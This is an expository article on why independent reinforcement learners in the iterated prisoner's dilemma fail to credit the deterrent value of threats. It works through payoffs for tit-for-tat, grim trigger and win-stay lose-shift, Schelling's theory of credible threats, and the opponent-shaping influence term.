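# Why independent reinforcement learners cannot value the deterrent effect of a threat

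## The iterated prisoner's dilemma and learners that take their partner as fixed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. When two such agents learn side by side, one can threaten the other by being ready to penalize it for a certain action. If the threat works, the agent making it never has to carry it out, and so never receives a reward for doing so. It is therefore not obvious what would teach a trial-and-error learner to keep the threat.

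The usual test case is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game so small that one can write out everything a player might do.

### The game

Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D), without seeing the other's choice. The other player is the agent's partner, even where their interests conflict; many papers write "opponent" or "co-player". Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, used these payoffs, with the agent's own payoff first in each cell:

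| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

In symbols, $r_{CC}=-1$, $r_{CD}=-3$, $r_{DC}=0$ and $r_{DD}=-2$, where the first letter is the agent's own action. Any payoffs with $r_{DC} > r_{CC} > r_{DD} > r_{CD}$ make a prisoner's dilemma. A common extra condition is $2r_{CC} > r_{CD} + r_{DC}$, which makes steady cooperation better than taking turns exploiting each other. With the payoffs in the table, defecting raises the agent's payoff by exactly 1 and lowers the partner's by exactly 2, whatever the partner does. If the two meet only once, each does better by defecting, and both end up with −2 when they could have had −1.

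In the iterated game, the same two players play repeatedly. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives a reward $t$ rounds away a weight of $\gamma^t$, and an agent's return is the weighted sum of its rewards. One can also read $\gamma$ as the chance that the game continues for another round. Foerster and colleagues set it to 0.96, so a payoff seventeen rounds away has about half the weight of an immediate one. With this value, endless mutual cooperation has a return of −25 and endless mutual defection a return of −50. Repetition also allows equilibria in which both players cooperate, because each can respond to the other's earlier moves.

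### Four policies with a memory of one round

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. A memory-one policy depends only on what both players did in the previous round, which gives four possible states: CC, CD, DC and DD, again with the agent's own action first, so the agent's CD is its partner's DC. Such a policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for each of the four states and one for the opening round. The restriction to memory-one policies is less limiting than it seems. Foerster and colleagues justify it with a result by William Press and Freeman Dyson, who proved that a player with a good memory-one policy can effectively force the whole game to be played as a memory-one game.

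Four of these policies recur throughout the literature:

| Policy | after CC | after CD | after DC | after DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | D | D | C |

Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's last action. It won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournament for this game, as Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) recount in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*. Grim trigger, in its memory-one form, cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round. Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, cooperates if both players chose the same action in the previous round and otherwise defects. It gets its name because this is equivalent to repeating an action after a good result (0 or −1) and switching after a bad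 one (−2 or −3).

By convention, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift open with cooperation, as tit-for-tat does. Two players who share any of these three policies therefore cooperate forever and use only the first column of the table. The policies differ after one player defects once by accident. Two tit-for-tat players then take turns defecting indefinitely, two grim-trigger players never cooperate again, and two win-stay, lose-shift players both defect for one round and then return to cooperating. The threat in each policy is the D in the second column, which follows a partner's lone defection. A learner gets no experience of that column while its partner keeps cooperating.

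### Q-learning

A Q-learner keeps a table of values $Q(s,a)$. Each entry estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. With four states and two actions there are eight entries. After each round the learner corrects one of them:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state, and $b$ ranges over the actions available in $s'$. The bracket is the gap between the action's value as estimated from this round and its old table entry, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of that gap to close. The learner mostly takes the action with the higher entry, but with a small probability $\epsilon$ it tries the other one.

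The partner's action affects this rule through $r$ and $s'$, but the update does not record that the partner caused any difference in them. Suppose a learner with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.96$ defects in state CC, where its entry for defecting is −30. If the partner cooperates, the reward is 0 and the new state is DC, where the better entry is, say, −35. The target is then $0.96 \times (-35) = -33.6$, and the entry moves to −30.36. If the partner defects instead, the reward is −2 and the new state is DD, where the better entry is, say, −40. The target is then $-2 + 0.96 \times (-40) = -40.4$, and the entry moves to −31.04.

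Over many rounds the partner's choices average out. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, write the values that the updates aim at as an average over the partner's policy $\pi_2$:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{a_2} \pi_2(a_2 \mid s)\left[\,r_{a a_2} + \gamma \max_{b} Q^*(a a_2,\, b)\right]$$

The partner's action is $a_2$, and the pair $a a_2$ is both the outcome of the round and the next state.

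### Gradient ascent

The other standard method does without a table of values and adjusts the policy directly. Let $\theta_1$ stand for the numbers that define the agent's policy and $\theta_2$ for those that define its partner's. The agent's expected return $V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ depends on both. At each step the agent moves its own numbers a little way in the direction that raises its return fastest:

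$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\, \nabla_{\theta_1} V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$$

The step size is $\delta$, and the symbol $\nabla_{\theta_1}$ means the derivative with respect to $\theta_1$ alone, with $\theta_2$ held constant. For two memory-one policies one can calculate $V_1$ exactly. In larger games the agent has to estimate the derivative from samples of play, by the policy-gradient formula:

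$$\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla_{\theta_1} \log \pi_1(a_t \mid s_t)\,\bigl(R_t - b(s_t)\bigr)\right]$$

$R_t$ is the return from round $t$ onwards and $b(s_t)$ is a baseline, typically the agent's usual return from that state. An action becomes more probable if better results than usual followed it. $R_t$ combines the effects of the partner's behaviour with those of everything else that happened after the action.

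### The stationarity assumption

Both rules come from the study of a single agent under the stationarity assumption, which is that the probabilities of each reward and each next state, given the present state and the agent's action, are the same at every time $t$. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, explain that an action in a given state then keeps the same expected reward, so past experience stays relevant. Q-learning's convergence guarantee requires a stationary environment. The table then converges to the true values $Q^*$, provided the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often and lowers its learning rate at a suitable pace.

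A partner fits into this scheme if one counts its policy among the laws of the environment. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the environment as the agent meets it like this, for two players:

$$T_1(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{a_2} \pi_2(a_2 \mid s)\; T(s' \mid s, a, a_2)$$

$T$ is the game's own rule for getting from one state to the next. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the next state is the pair of actions just played, so all the uncertainty in $T_1$ comes from $\pi_2$. A player who assumes a stationary environment is therefore assuming that the five probabilities in its partner's policy never change.

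A learner that takes its partner as fixed assumes that the partner's rule for choosing actions does not change, although the actions themselves may. Tit-for-tat is a fixed policy in this sense, even though a tit-for-tat player changes its action whenever its partner does. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues call such policies stationary because they depend on past actions and not on the round number. A learner facing a partner locked into tit-for-tat therefore has an ordinary single-agent problem. Its updates will reflect the retaliation that defection brings in the next round, and the convergence guarantee holds.

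An independent learner, called a naive learner in some papers, improves its own reward while treating its partner's current policy as fixed. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) uses "independent learners" for agents that apply Q-learning while ignoring other agents. It contrasts them with joint-action learners, which keep a value for each pair of actions and estimate how often the partner plays each of its actions.

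The assumption that the partner is fixed is false once the partner learns too. Suppose that early in training the partner cooperates half the time after CC. Defecting in that state then brings an average immediate reward of −1. Later, when the partner has learned to defect there nine times in ten, the same action brings −1.8. The agent's return can fall in this way even though its own policy hasn't changed, a point that *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes in general form. *The world of Independent learners is not Markovian* (Laurent, Matignon and Le Fort-Piat, 2011) gives formal conditions under which the current state is no longer enough to predict what comes next, because the partner's action depends on what it has learned, and so on the history of play.

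Single-agent learners face a milder form of the problem. As Albrecht and colleagues point out, a lone Q-learner also has a moving target, because it corrects each estimate using other estimates that are still changing. But its environment stays fixed. With two learners, the partner's policy changes too, because the partner is adapting to rewards that depend partly on the agent's own policy. The later $\theta_2$ is therefore partly a consequence of the earlier $\theta_1$, and a derivative that holds $\theta_2$ constant omits that dependence.

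Without the guarantee, the outcome depends a good deal on the partners an independent learner trains with, even when the learning rule stays the same. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of independent gradient learners averaged −1.98 per round over 50 training runs by Foerster and colleagues, almost the payoff of permanent mutual defection. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, also found that agents ended in mutual defection when they trained only against one another. But independent learners with access to the whole history of an episode learned to cooperate when they spent half their episodes against randomly drawn memory-one policies. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), pairs of selfish gradient learners again ended in defection, but a population of them escaped it once their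 learning rates varied.

### Why people use it anyway, and what else they have tried

Independent learning is easy to implement because a designer can take single-agent code and run one copy per agent. A central learner that chooses for every agent, by contrast, has to consider every combination of their actions. Three agents with six actions each have 216 combinations, and five have 7,776. In a foraging task with two agents that Albrecht and colleagues describe, independent Q-learners found the solution faster than a central learner because each had 6 actions to explore per state instead of 36. A central learner also needs a single reward to maximise. In the prisoner's dilemma, one could add the two payoffs together, but that would remove the conflict of interest that makes the game worth studying.

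Independent learning often works well. Claus and Boutilier found that in repeated games where all agents share the same reward, joint-action learners did little better than independent ones, despite having more information. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes independent learning as often surprisingly effective when the agents are alike, share parameters and receive frequent rewards, though the same chapter calls the method's hidden assumption false. In most of these favourable cases, no agent has a motive to threaten another.

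Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort the responses to a changing partner into five kinds, in order of sophistication, and illustrate each with the prisoner's dilemma. The simplest is to ignore the change. An agent whose partner cooperates a quarter of the time, whatever happens, will correctly learn to defect, but will have the wrong policy if that partner switches to tit-for-tat. The second is to forget, which means giving recent experience more weight and continuing to adjust. Third, an agent that knows in advance which policies its partner may switch between can prepare for those, but will do poorly against any others. Fourth, an agent without that knowledge can build a model of the partner from observed play, notice when the model stops fitting, and derive a new reply. In the fifth, which they call theory of mind, the agent assumes that its partner is reasoning about it, and works out the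 best reply to a partner who is working out a best reply to it.

Forgetting and modelling both help the agent choose a better reply by giving it a more accurate picture of its partner, but the agent still doesn't consider how its own policy will change the partner's next one. Even predicting the partner's learning is not enough. Foerster and colleagues cite earlier work by Chongjie Zhang and Victor Lesser in which agents forecast the partner's next update, but only to reply to the policy they expect to face. Theory of mind comes closer, because what the partner does now depends on what it believes about the agent, but the agent still chooses a best reply to the partner it has imagined. Learning-aware methods, which *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) discusses as opponent shaping, give up the stationarity assumption altogether. The agent treats its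 partner as a learner and tries to influence what the partner learns.

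## What a threat is, and when carrying it out pays

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a threat is the part of a player's policy that would lower the partner's payoff if the partner did a certain thing. It is not a statement, as in everyday speech, because the players cannot make statements to each other. In tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift, the threat is to play D after CD, a round in which the player cooperated and the partner defected. Always defect also plays D after CD, but this threatens nothing because it defects whatever the partner does.

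To punish is to carry out a threat. An agent can hold a threat for thousands of rounds without punishing once. The deterrent effect is what the agent gains from its partner not doing, or no longer doing, the act the threat is meant to prevent. This gain can be large. If an agent always cooperates, its partner does best by defecting in every round. The agent then receives −3 a round, which gives a return of −75 at a discount factor of 0.96. If the agent instead plays grim trigger and its partner responds by always cooperating, the agent's return is −25. The deterrent effect is the difference of 50, which the agent gains without ever defecting.

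### Threats, warnings and revenge

The economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) uses "threat" in a narrower sense. People who say they will fight if attacked, or cut their price if a competitor does, are only communicating their incentives, since they would want to do these things anyway when the time came. Schelling was interested in people who threaten something they would have no incentive to do, such as a driver who threatens to bump any car that won't yield, or a union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents. Carrying out the threat would do them no good before the event or after it. They may still have good reason to bind themselves to it in advance, because "the threat and not its fulfillment gains the end", and they are less likely to have to carry it out when they are more certain to do so.

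In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) proposed separate words for the two cases. Someone who tells a trespasser that they will call the police is giving a warning, because they would plainly want to do so, whereas someone who says they will shoot is making a threat.

He illustrated the point with a small game in which one player, Column, moves first and chooses I or II. The other player, Row, then chooses i or ii. If Column chooses I, Row gets 1 from i and 0 from ii, so Row chooses i and Column gets 2. Suppose Row can commit beforehand to answering I with ii, and II with i. Column then gets 0 from choosing I and 1 from choosing II, so it chooses II, which is what Row wanted. Row threatened to take 0 instead of 1 if Column chose I, but it doesn't have to carry out the threat because Column chooses II.

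Only the order of the payoffs matters here. Schelling argued that threatening to smash an old car with a new one may work well, as long as the owner of the old car believes the threat. He disagreed with the game theorists Luce and Raiffa, who held that a threat is plausible only if carrying it out would hurt the other party more than the threatener.

He also observed that an ordinary commitment fixes what a player will do, whereas a threat fixes how the player will react to what the other does. A memory-one policy specifies one such reaction for each outcome of the previous round.

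People who want revenge want the offender to suffer for a past act, and would punish even if it could not change anyone's later behaviour. Schelling mentions that a person can make a threat believable by pretending to have this motive, though he suspects that the pretence is easiest for people who really are vengeful. An agent rewarded only with its own payoffs has no such motive unless a designer adds one.

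The policy alone doesn't show whether a defection is a threat in Schelling's sense or only a warning. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger, for example, both play D after CD. To tell whether that D is a threat or a warning, one has to work out what the agent would gain or lose by defecting at that point, which depends on what its partner is about to do.

### Credibility

A threat is credible if the threatener would want to carry it out when the time came. When Churchill said that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody thought he had deliberated over whether that was the right policy. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling contrasts this with declaring war on Germany over an attack on Poland, which was a matter of policy. His chapter deals with this harder kind of threat, which other people won't take for granted.

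To make such a threat believable, people have to change their own incentives, or at least appear to. They can stake their reputation on it, sign a contract with a third party, or hand the decision to an agent whose salary depends on carrying the threat out. A driver can speed up until he can no longer stop.

Game theorists test for credibility by strengthening the usual definition of equilibrium, the Nash equilibrium, in which each of two policies is a best reply to the other. The Nash definition compares only the returns from whole games, so it allows a threat that would be ruinous to carry out, as long as nobody triggers it. In an example from a citation in the Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Bulletin Autumn‧Winter 2003*, company A has a monopoly, and competitor B stays out of the market for fear of a price war. This is an equilibrium, but if B knows that A would lose heavily in a price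 war, B may enter, and no price war follows.

Reinhard Selten first made the stronger test precise. Two policies are subgame perfect if each is a best reply to the other from every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches while both players keep to their policies. According to the abstract of his *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten introduced the idea to rule out policies that prescribe something other than equilibrium behaviour in unreached parts of a game. He received the 1994 Nobel memorial prize in economics for two papers on the subject. The University of Bonn's page on him says these papers drastically reduced the set of Nash equilibria by excluding threats that are not credible.

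There is a shortcut for checking every point. *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a set of course notes from Northwestern University, states it as the one-deviation property: a pair of policies is subgame perfect if neither player can ever gain by changing a single action and then going back to its policy. With memory-one policies, there are only four states to check. The threat deters if defecting does not pay in CC, and it is credible if punishing pays in CD.

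If punishment keeps following a Q-learner's defections, the value it gives to defecting falls, even if the punisher loses by punishing. The Q-learner needs no belief about whether its partner will want to punish, but it can learn of a threat only by triggering it. The punisher may be a learner too. Fixing its policy at tit-for-tat would commit it as firmly as any of Schelling's contracts could, but an agent that keeps learning has made no commitment. It will stop playing D after CD if its table comes to show a higher value for cooperating there. The credibility test makes the same comparison in that state, and Usui and Ueda (2021) note in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* that the policies which survive when two learners take turns finding best replies to each other resemble the subgame perfect ones.

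### Reaction and learning

An agent can benefit later from punishing its partner because the partner reacts or because the partner learns. A reaction is a change in the partner's actions that its current policy already prescribes. For example, a partner playing win-stay, lose-shift cooperates after a round in which both players defected. If the agent's punishment produces such a round, the partner then cooperates without changing its policy. Learning changes the policy itself, so the partner acts differently the next time it is in the same state.

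Schelling writes that if two parties will have to negotiate again, the one making a threat can point out that carrying it out would make its later threats credible. He adds that it may be worth carrying out a threat to teach the other party a lesson, even when doing so hurts the party that made it.

A Q-learner learns slowly from punishment. Suppose the partner has a learning rate of 0.1 and has just defected from mutual cooperation (CC). The punishment comes one round later, when the partner is already in state DC, and lowers its payoff by 2. Ignoring the effect on the next state, this lowers the value of whatever action the partner took in DC by 0.2. Some of that loss can reach the value of the original defection only when the partner next defects from CC, and then it amounts to at most 0.1 × 0.96 × 0.2, or about 0.02. An agent that wants to change its partner's policy this way will therefore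 probably have to punish many times.

An independent learner treats its partner's policy as fixed, so its values include the partner's reactions but not the effect of its own actions on the partner's learning. The learner can still have a reason to punish, because a threat can deter the partner without changing its policy if that policy already responds to punishment.

One can test that premise on the three policies. In each case, both players use the same policy, neither learns, and they cooperate until the partner defects once by accident. Punishing is worthwhile if it brings the agent a higher return than forgiving, where forgiving means cooperating for one round and then returning to the policy. The threat deters if a player who defects once from CC and then returns to the policy gets less than the −25 that unbroken cooperation brings.

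### Tit-for-tat

After the partner's lapse the agent is in state CD, and tit-for-tat calls for it to defect. The partner is about to cooperate, because it copies the agent's last action, which was C. If the agent retaliates, it therefore gets 0. In the next round it copies the partner's C while the partner copies its D, and it gets −3. The payoffs then alternate between 0 and −3 for good. Averaged over the rounds, with each round weighted by the discount factor, this comes to

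$$\frac{0 - 3 \times 0.96}{1 + 0.96} \approx -1.47$$

If the agent forgives, both players cooperate from then on and the agent gets −1 a round, for a total return of −25. If it retaliates, its total return is −36.73. Tit-for-tat's threat is a threat in Schelling's full sense because the agent would rather not carry it out when the time comes.

Now take a player who defects from CC without provocation. Its partner is about to cooperate, so it gets 0. Then it copies the partner's C while the partner copies its D, and it gets −3, and so on. These are the same payoffs as before, in the same order. Defecting is unprofitable if they are worth less than steady cooperation:

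$$\frac{-3\gamma}{1+\gamma} < -1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \gamma > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Retaliating is unprofitable under exactly the same condition. Tit-for-tat deters, in other words, exactly when carrying out its threat costs the punisher.

This is because a tit-for-tat partner responds only to the agent's last move, so it answers a justified retaliation just as it would an unprovoked defection. With these payoffs, defecting raises the agent's payoff by 1 now, and the partner's response lowers it by 2 in the next round. The net effect is 1 − 2γ, or −0.92, whatever state the agent is in. The best reply to tit-for-tat is therefore to cooperate every time, even straight after the partner has defected. To make the agent retaliate anyway, a designer would have to add a reward of more than 0.92 for each retaliation.

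Northwestern University's notes add 3 to each of these payoffs and reach the same threshold. Defecting against tit-for-tat, whether once, for several rounds or forever, is unprofitable if the discount factor is at least 1/2. Retaliating is worthwhile only if the discount factor is at most 1/2. Two tit-for-tat players are therefore in a Nash equilibrium at any discount factor of at least 1/2, but the equilibrium is subgame perfect only at exactly 1/2.

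Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988), in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, had found the general form of this coincidence and called the equilibrium "accidental". It exists only when the payoffs and discount factor satisfy one exact relation, and any sequence of actions is then a best reply to tit-for-tat. With the payoffs here and a discount factor of 1/2, the loss of 2 is discounted to 1 and cancels the gain of 1, so the player's return is the same whatever it does.

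They also proved a broader result. If one player's policy depends only on what the other has done, however far back it looks, the pair of policies can stay subgame perfect over a range of discount factors only if both players always defect. The proof uses the fact that the first player's own past defections don't affect its future behaviour, so they don't affect the other player's prospects either. For the other player to be choosing best replies throughout the range, it must treat the first player exactly as it would have if that player had not defected. The first player therefore defects, because it won't be punished.

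The threshold depends on the payoffs. Against tit-for-tat, forgiving does better than retaliating once the discount factor exceeds $(r_{DC}-r_{CC})/(r_{CC}-r_{CD})$. Usui and Ueda explain that a player who alternates between $r_{DC}$ and $r_{CD}$ then gets less in total than one who gets $r_{CC}$ every time.

### Grim trigger

Two grim-trigger players behave differently after the same accident. The agent's policy again calls for D, but now the partner's policy does too, because the partner's own defection has ended the mutual cooperation.

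If the agent punishes, both players defect from then on, and its return is −50. If it cooperates for one round, it gets −3 while the partner defects anyway, and then −2 forever, for a return of −51. Punishing is better by 1, the difference between $r_{DD}$ and $r_{CD}$, whatever the discount factor. This comparison involves no learning. The agent defects because its partner is about to defect, just as it would in a single round of the game, so grim trigger gives what Schelling calls a warning.

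The warning also deters. A player who defects from CC gets 0 once and −2 in every later round, which is −48 in all, against −25 for continuing to cooperate. In general, defecting stops being profitable once the discount factor reaches

$$\frac{r_{DC}-r_{CC}}{r_{DC}-r_{DD}} = \frac{0-(-1)}{0-(-2)} = \frac{1}{2}$$

and at exactly 1/2 the player breaks even. Below 1/2 the threat no longer deters, but the agent would still gain 1 by carrying it out.

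The threat is no longer credible if a player defects forever only after the *other* player has defected, which is how textbooks often define grim trigger. Northwestern University's notes show that this version is not subgame perfect. After a first defection, the offender has still seen only cooperation from the other player, so under its policy it cooperates once more while the punisher defects, though it would do better to defect too. The punisher would also do better to break the rule. Because the offender is about to cooperate, forgiving would keep both players at −1 a round, for a return of −25, while punishing gives the punisher 0 once and then −2 a round forever, for a return of −48. In the memory-one form, a defection by either player makes both defect, so punishing is a best reply.

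### Win-stay, lose-shift

Here, too, both players are about to defect after the partner's lapse, because they did different things in the last round. If the agent punishes, it gets −2. Both players have then done the same thing, so both return to cooperation, and the agent's total return is −26. If the agent cooperates instead, it gets −3, and the players have again done different things. Both then defect in the following round, so cooperation returns one round later than if the agent had punished, and its total return is −27.96.

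Punishing is therefore worth 1.96 more. Of this, 1 comes from not cooperating with a defecting partner, and 0.96 from returning to mutual cooperation a round sooner. Forgiving the partner by continuing to cooperate would never restore cooperation. Bertrand and colleagues use the same comparison in proving that win-stay, lose-shift can be subgame perfect. After a round in which the players acted differently, cooperating only delays the round of mutual defection that makes their actions match again.

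The difficulty is that the punishment is so mild. A player who defects from CC gets 0, then −2, and then −1 as before. It has gained 1 in the first round and lost 1 in the second, and the discount factor makes the loss slightly smaller than the gain. Its return is −24.96 instead of −25. For the threat to deter, the discount factor would have to exceed

$$\frac{r_{DC}-r_{CC}}{r_{CC}-r_{DD}} = \frac{0-(-1)}{-1-(-2)} = 1$$

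which is impossible. The numerator is the temptation to defect, and the denominator is what one round of mutual defection costs. A partner who noticed could defect in every round, get 0 and −2 by turns, and average about −0.98. The advantage over cooperating is tiny, but it is there at every discount factor.

This result depends on the payoffs more than the other two do. In the experiments of Bertrand and colleagues, the ratio is 0.125, well below the discount factor of 0.6, so win-stay, lose-shift deters. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) found the policy to be common among Q-learners and rare among people. It varied the reward for mutual cooperation while keeping the temptation payoff at 50 and the payoff for mutual defection at 25. With a reward of 32, the ratio is 18/7, and win-stay, lose-shift can never deter. The ratio falls to 2/3 with a reward of 40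 and to about 0.09 with a reward of 48.

### What makes a punishment pay

| Both players use | Return after defecting once from CC | Does the threat deter? | Return from punishing | Return from forgiving | Does carrying it out pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | −36.73 | Yes | −36.73 | −25 | No |
| Grim trigger | −48 | Yes | −50 | −51 | Yes |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | −24.96 | No | −26 | −27.96 | Yes |

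The premise is therefore false as it stands, because with two of these policies punishing raises the punisher's return even against a partner who never learns. That gain does not come from deterrence. Tit-for-tat deters, yet carrying out its threat is a loss, whereas carrying out the threat in win-stay, lose-shift is a gain even though the policy fails to deter with these payoffs. Grim trigger both deters and makes punishing a gain at a discount factor of 0.96. At 0.4 it would no longer deter, but punishing would be worth just as much.

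Whether an agent gains by carrying out a threat depends on its partner's present policy. A grim-trigger agent gains 1 by punishing a grim-trigger partner, as above. Suppose instead that the partner plays tit-for-tat, has defected once by accident, and is about to cooperate. If the agent forgives the defection, the two go on cooperating and its return is −25. If it punishes, it gets 0 and then −2 forever, for a return of −48. Carrying out the threat now lowers the agent's return by 23, even though the threat is the same and would give any partner tempted to defect as much to fear. An independent learner with accurate values would keep the threat against the grim-trigger partner and drop it against the tit-for-tat partner. In neither case would it give the threat any credit for the rounds in which its partner had cooperated.

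When an independent learner keeps a threat that deters, as with grim trigger, the deterrence is a by-product. The agent keeps D as its response to CD because its partner is about to defect there. The same D also makes defection unprofitable for the partner, which benefits both of them, but the agent doesn't include this effect in its calculation.

A narrower version of the premise is still true. If a punishment loses against the partner's present policy, only a change in that policy can make up the loss. The amounts may be quite small. An agent loses 0.92 by retaliating once against a tit-for-tat partner and then going back to cooperation, and it loses 2 each time the partner defects. If the retaliation led the partner to defect just one fewer time within the next nineteen rounds, and nothing else changed, that would make up the loss. An agent that treats its partner's policy as fixed counts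 the loss of 0.92 but not the gain from fewer defections.

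## What the independent learner's update leaves out

The argument that an independent learner counts the cost of a punishment, but not the benefit of what its partner learns from it, has six steps:

1. An agent's return depends on its partner's policy as well as its own.
2. The partner is learning, and what it learns depends on how the agent treats it.
3. A change in the agent's policy therefore affects its return twice: immediately, against the partner as it is now, and later, because the partner will have learned something different.
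4. An independent learner's update measures only the immediate effect.
5. If the partner's present policy does not respond to punishment, a threat can deter only by changing what the partner learns.
6. An independent learner therefore gives such a threat no credit for deterring, and if carrying it out is costly, its updates weaken the threat.

The fifth step sets aside partners like the grim-trigger player, against whom punishing pays in itself.

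The first three steps apply to more than threats. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, illustrate them with a game in which nobody punishes anybody:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Row plays Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Row always gets 1 more from Down than from Up. But if Row keeps playing Down, an attentive Column will settle on Left, and Row will get 2. If Row keeps playing Up, Column will come to prefer Right, and Row will get 3. Shoham and colleagues conclude that an agent learning beside others is also teaching them. An independent learner in Row's position will end up playing Down, because it compares its two actions against whatever Column is doing at the time.

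The fourth step is nearly true by definition, because an independent learner treats its partner's policy as fixed. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), people typically train agents in this short-sighted way.

### The direct part and the influence term

To keep the algebra short, let each policy consist of a single number, $\theta_1$ for the agent and $\theta_2$ for its partner. The partner improves its own return $V_2$ by a gradient step of size $\eta$:

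$$\theta_2' = \theta_2 + \eta\,\frac{\partial V_2}{\partial \theta_2}$$

In the next game the agent's return is $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2')$. The agent's number appears in this expression twice, once openly and once inside $\theta_2'$, because the partner's gradient depends on how the agent behaves. By the chain rule, the total derivative is

$$\frac{dV_1}{d\theta_1} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial \theta_1}}_{\text{direct part}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial \theta_2}\cdot \eta\,\frac{\partial^2 V_2}{\partial \theta_1\,\partial \theta_2}}_{\text{influence term}}$$

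The direct part is the effect of the agent's policy on its return when the partner's policy is fixed. The influence term is the product of how much the agent's return changes with the partner's policy and how much the partner's update changes with the agent's policy. If either factor is zero, the agent has nothing to gain from influencing what its partner learns. With more than one parameter, the products become matrix products, but the two parts keep their meaning.

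An independent learner holds $\theta_2$ constant when it differentiates, so it follows only the direct part. Foerster and colleagues' learning rule, LOLA, adds the influence term.

Strictly, the direct part should use the partner's updated policy, since that is the policy the agent will face. Foerster and colleagues use the partner's current policy, which leaves out a correction that *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes.

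Kim, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of this division that covers a whole sequence of updates instead of a single step. The gradient of a later return has one term for the agent's current policy, one for its own later learning and one for its peers' later learning. An earlier method omitted the peers' term by assuming that the agent's behavior would not affect what its peers learned.

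They show with a tiny game that this omission can do harm. One agent chooses a number $x$ and the other a number $y$; the first receives $xy$ and the second $-xy$. If each takes one gradient step of size $\alpha$, the first agent's payoff becomes

$$(x + \alpha y)(y - \alpha x)$$

The second bracket is the opponent's new number, and it contains $x$. An agent that treats this bracket as a constant leaves $-\alpha(x+\alpha y)$ out of its derivative. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, an agent trained with the earlier method did worse and worse during training, while one trained with the extra term converged smoothly on a winning policy.

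### A transgressor and a punisher

A game with two probabilities shows how the two parts pull against each other when the agent's policy is a threat. In each round, player B transgresses with probability $q$, which gains B 2 and costs player A 5. If B has transgressed, A punishes with probability $p$, which costs A 1 and costs B 4. The average returns per round are

$$V_A = -q(5+p), \qquad V_B = q(2-4p)$$

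B gains on average by transgressing if A punishes less than half the time and loses if A punishes more than half the time, so the threat works when $p$ is above 0.5. It is a threat in Schelling's full sense because, once B has transgressed, A would rather avoid the loss of 1 from punishing.

A's direct part is the derivative of $V_A$ with respect to $p$, which is $-q$ and so is never positive. Against any fixed rate of transgression above zero, A does better to punish less, and if B never transgresses, A is indifferent.

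For the influence term, A's return changes by $-(5+p)$ for each unit of $q$. B's gradient is $2-4p$, so each unit of $p$ changes B's step by $-4\eta$. The product is

$$-(5+p)\times(-4\eta) = 4\eta(5+p)$$

which is always positive. Punishing more makes B's next policy less harmful, and A benefits from that.

Suppose A punishes 60% of the time and B transgresses 20% of the time. The direct part is −0.2 and the influence term is 22.4η. The influence term is the larger of the two as long as B's step size is above about 0.009. (The correction that Foerster and colleagues leave out would add only 0.4η.)

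With a step size of 0.1, if A stays at $p=0.6$, B's rate falls from 0.2 to 0.16, and A loses 0.896 in the next round. If A instead raises $p$ to 0.7, it loses an extra 0.02 in the present round, but B's rate falls to 0.12, and A loses only 0.684 in the next round, which is 0.212 less. An independent learner's update includes only the extra 0.02, so the learner lowers $p$.

Even the 0.212 is an underestimate, because B's rate will still be lower in the rounds after that. *Meta-Value Learning* (Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville, 2023) proposes judging a pair of policies by the discounted sum of returns over all later steps of learning, which would count those rounds too.

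### When both learn independently

Two independent learners may still keep the threat, because B is learning too. If A punishes often enough at the start, B may stop transgressing before A stops punishing.

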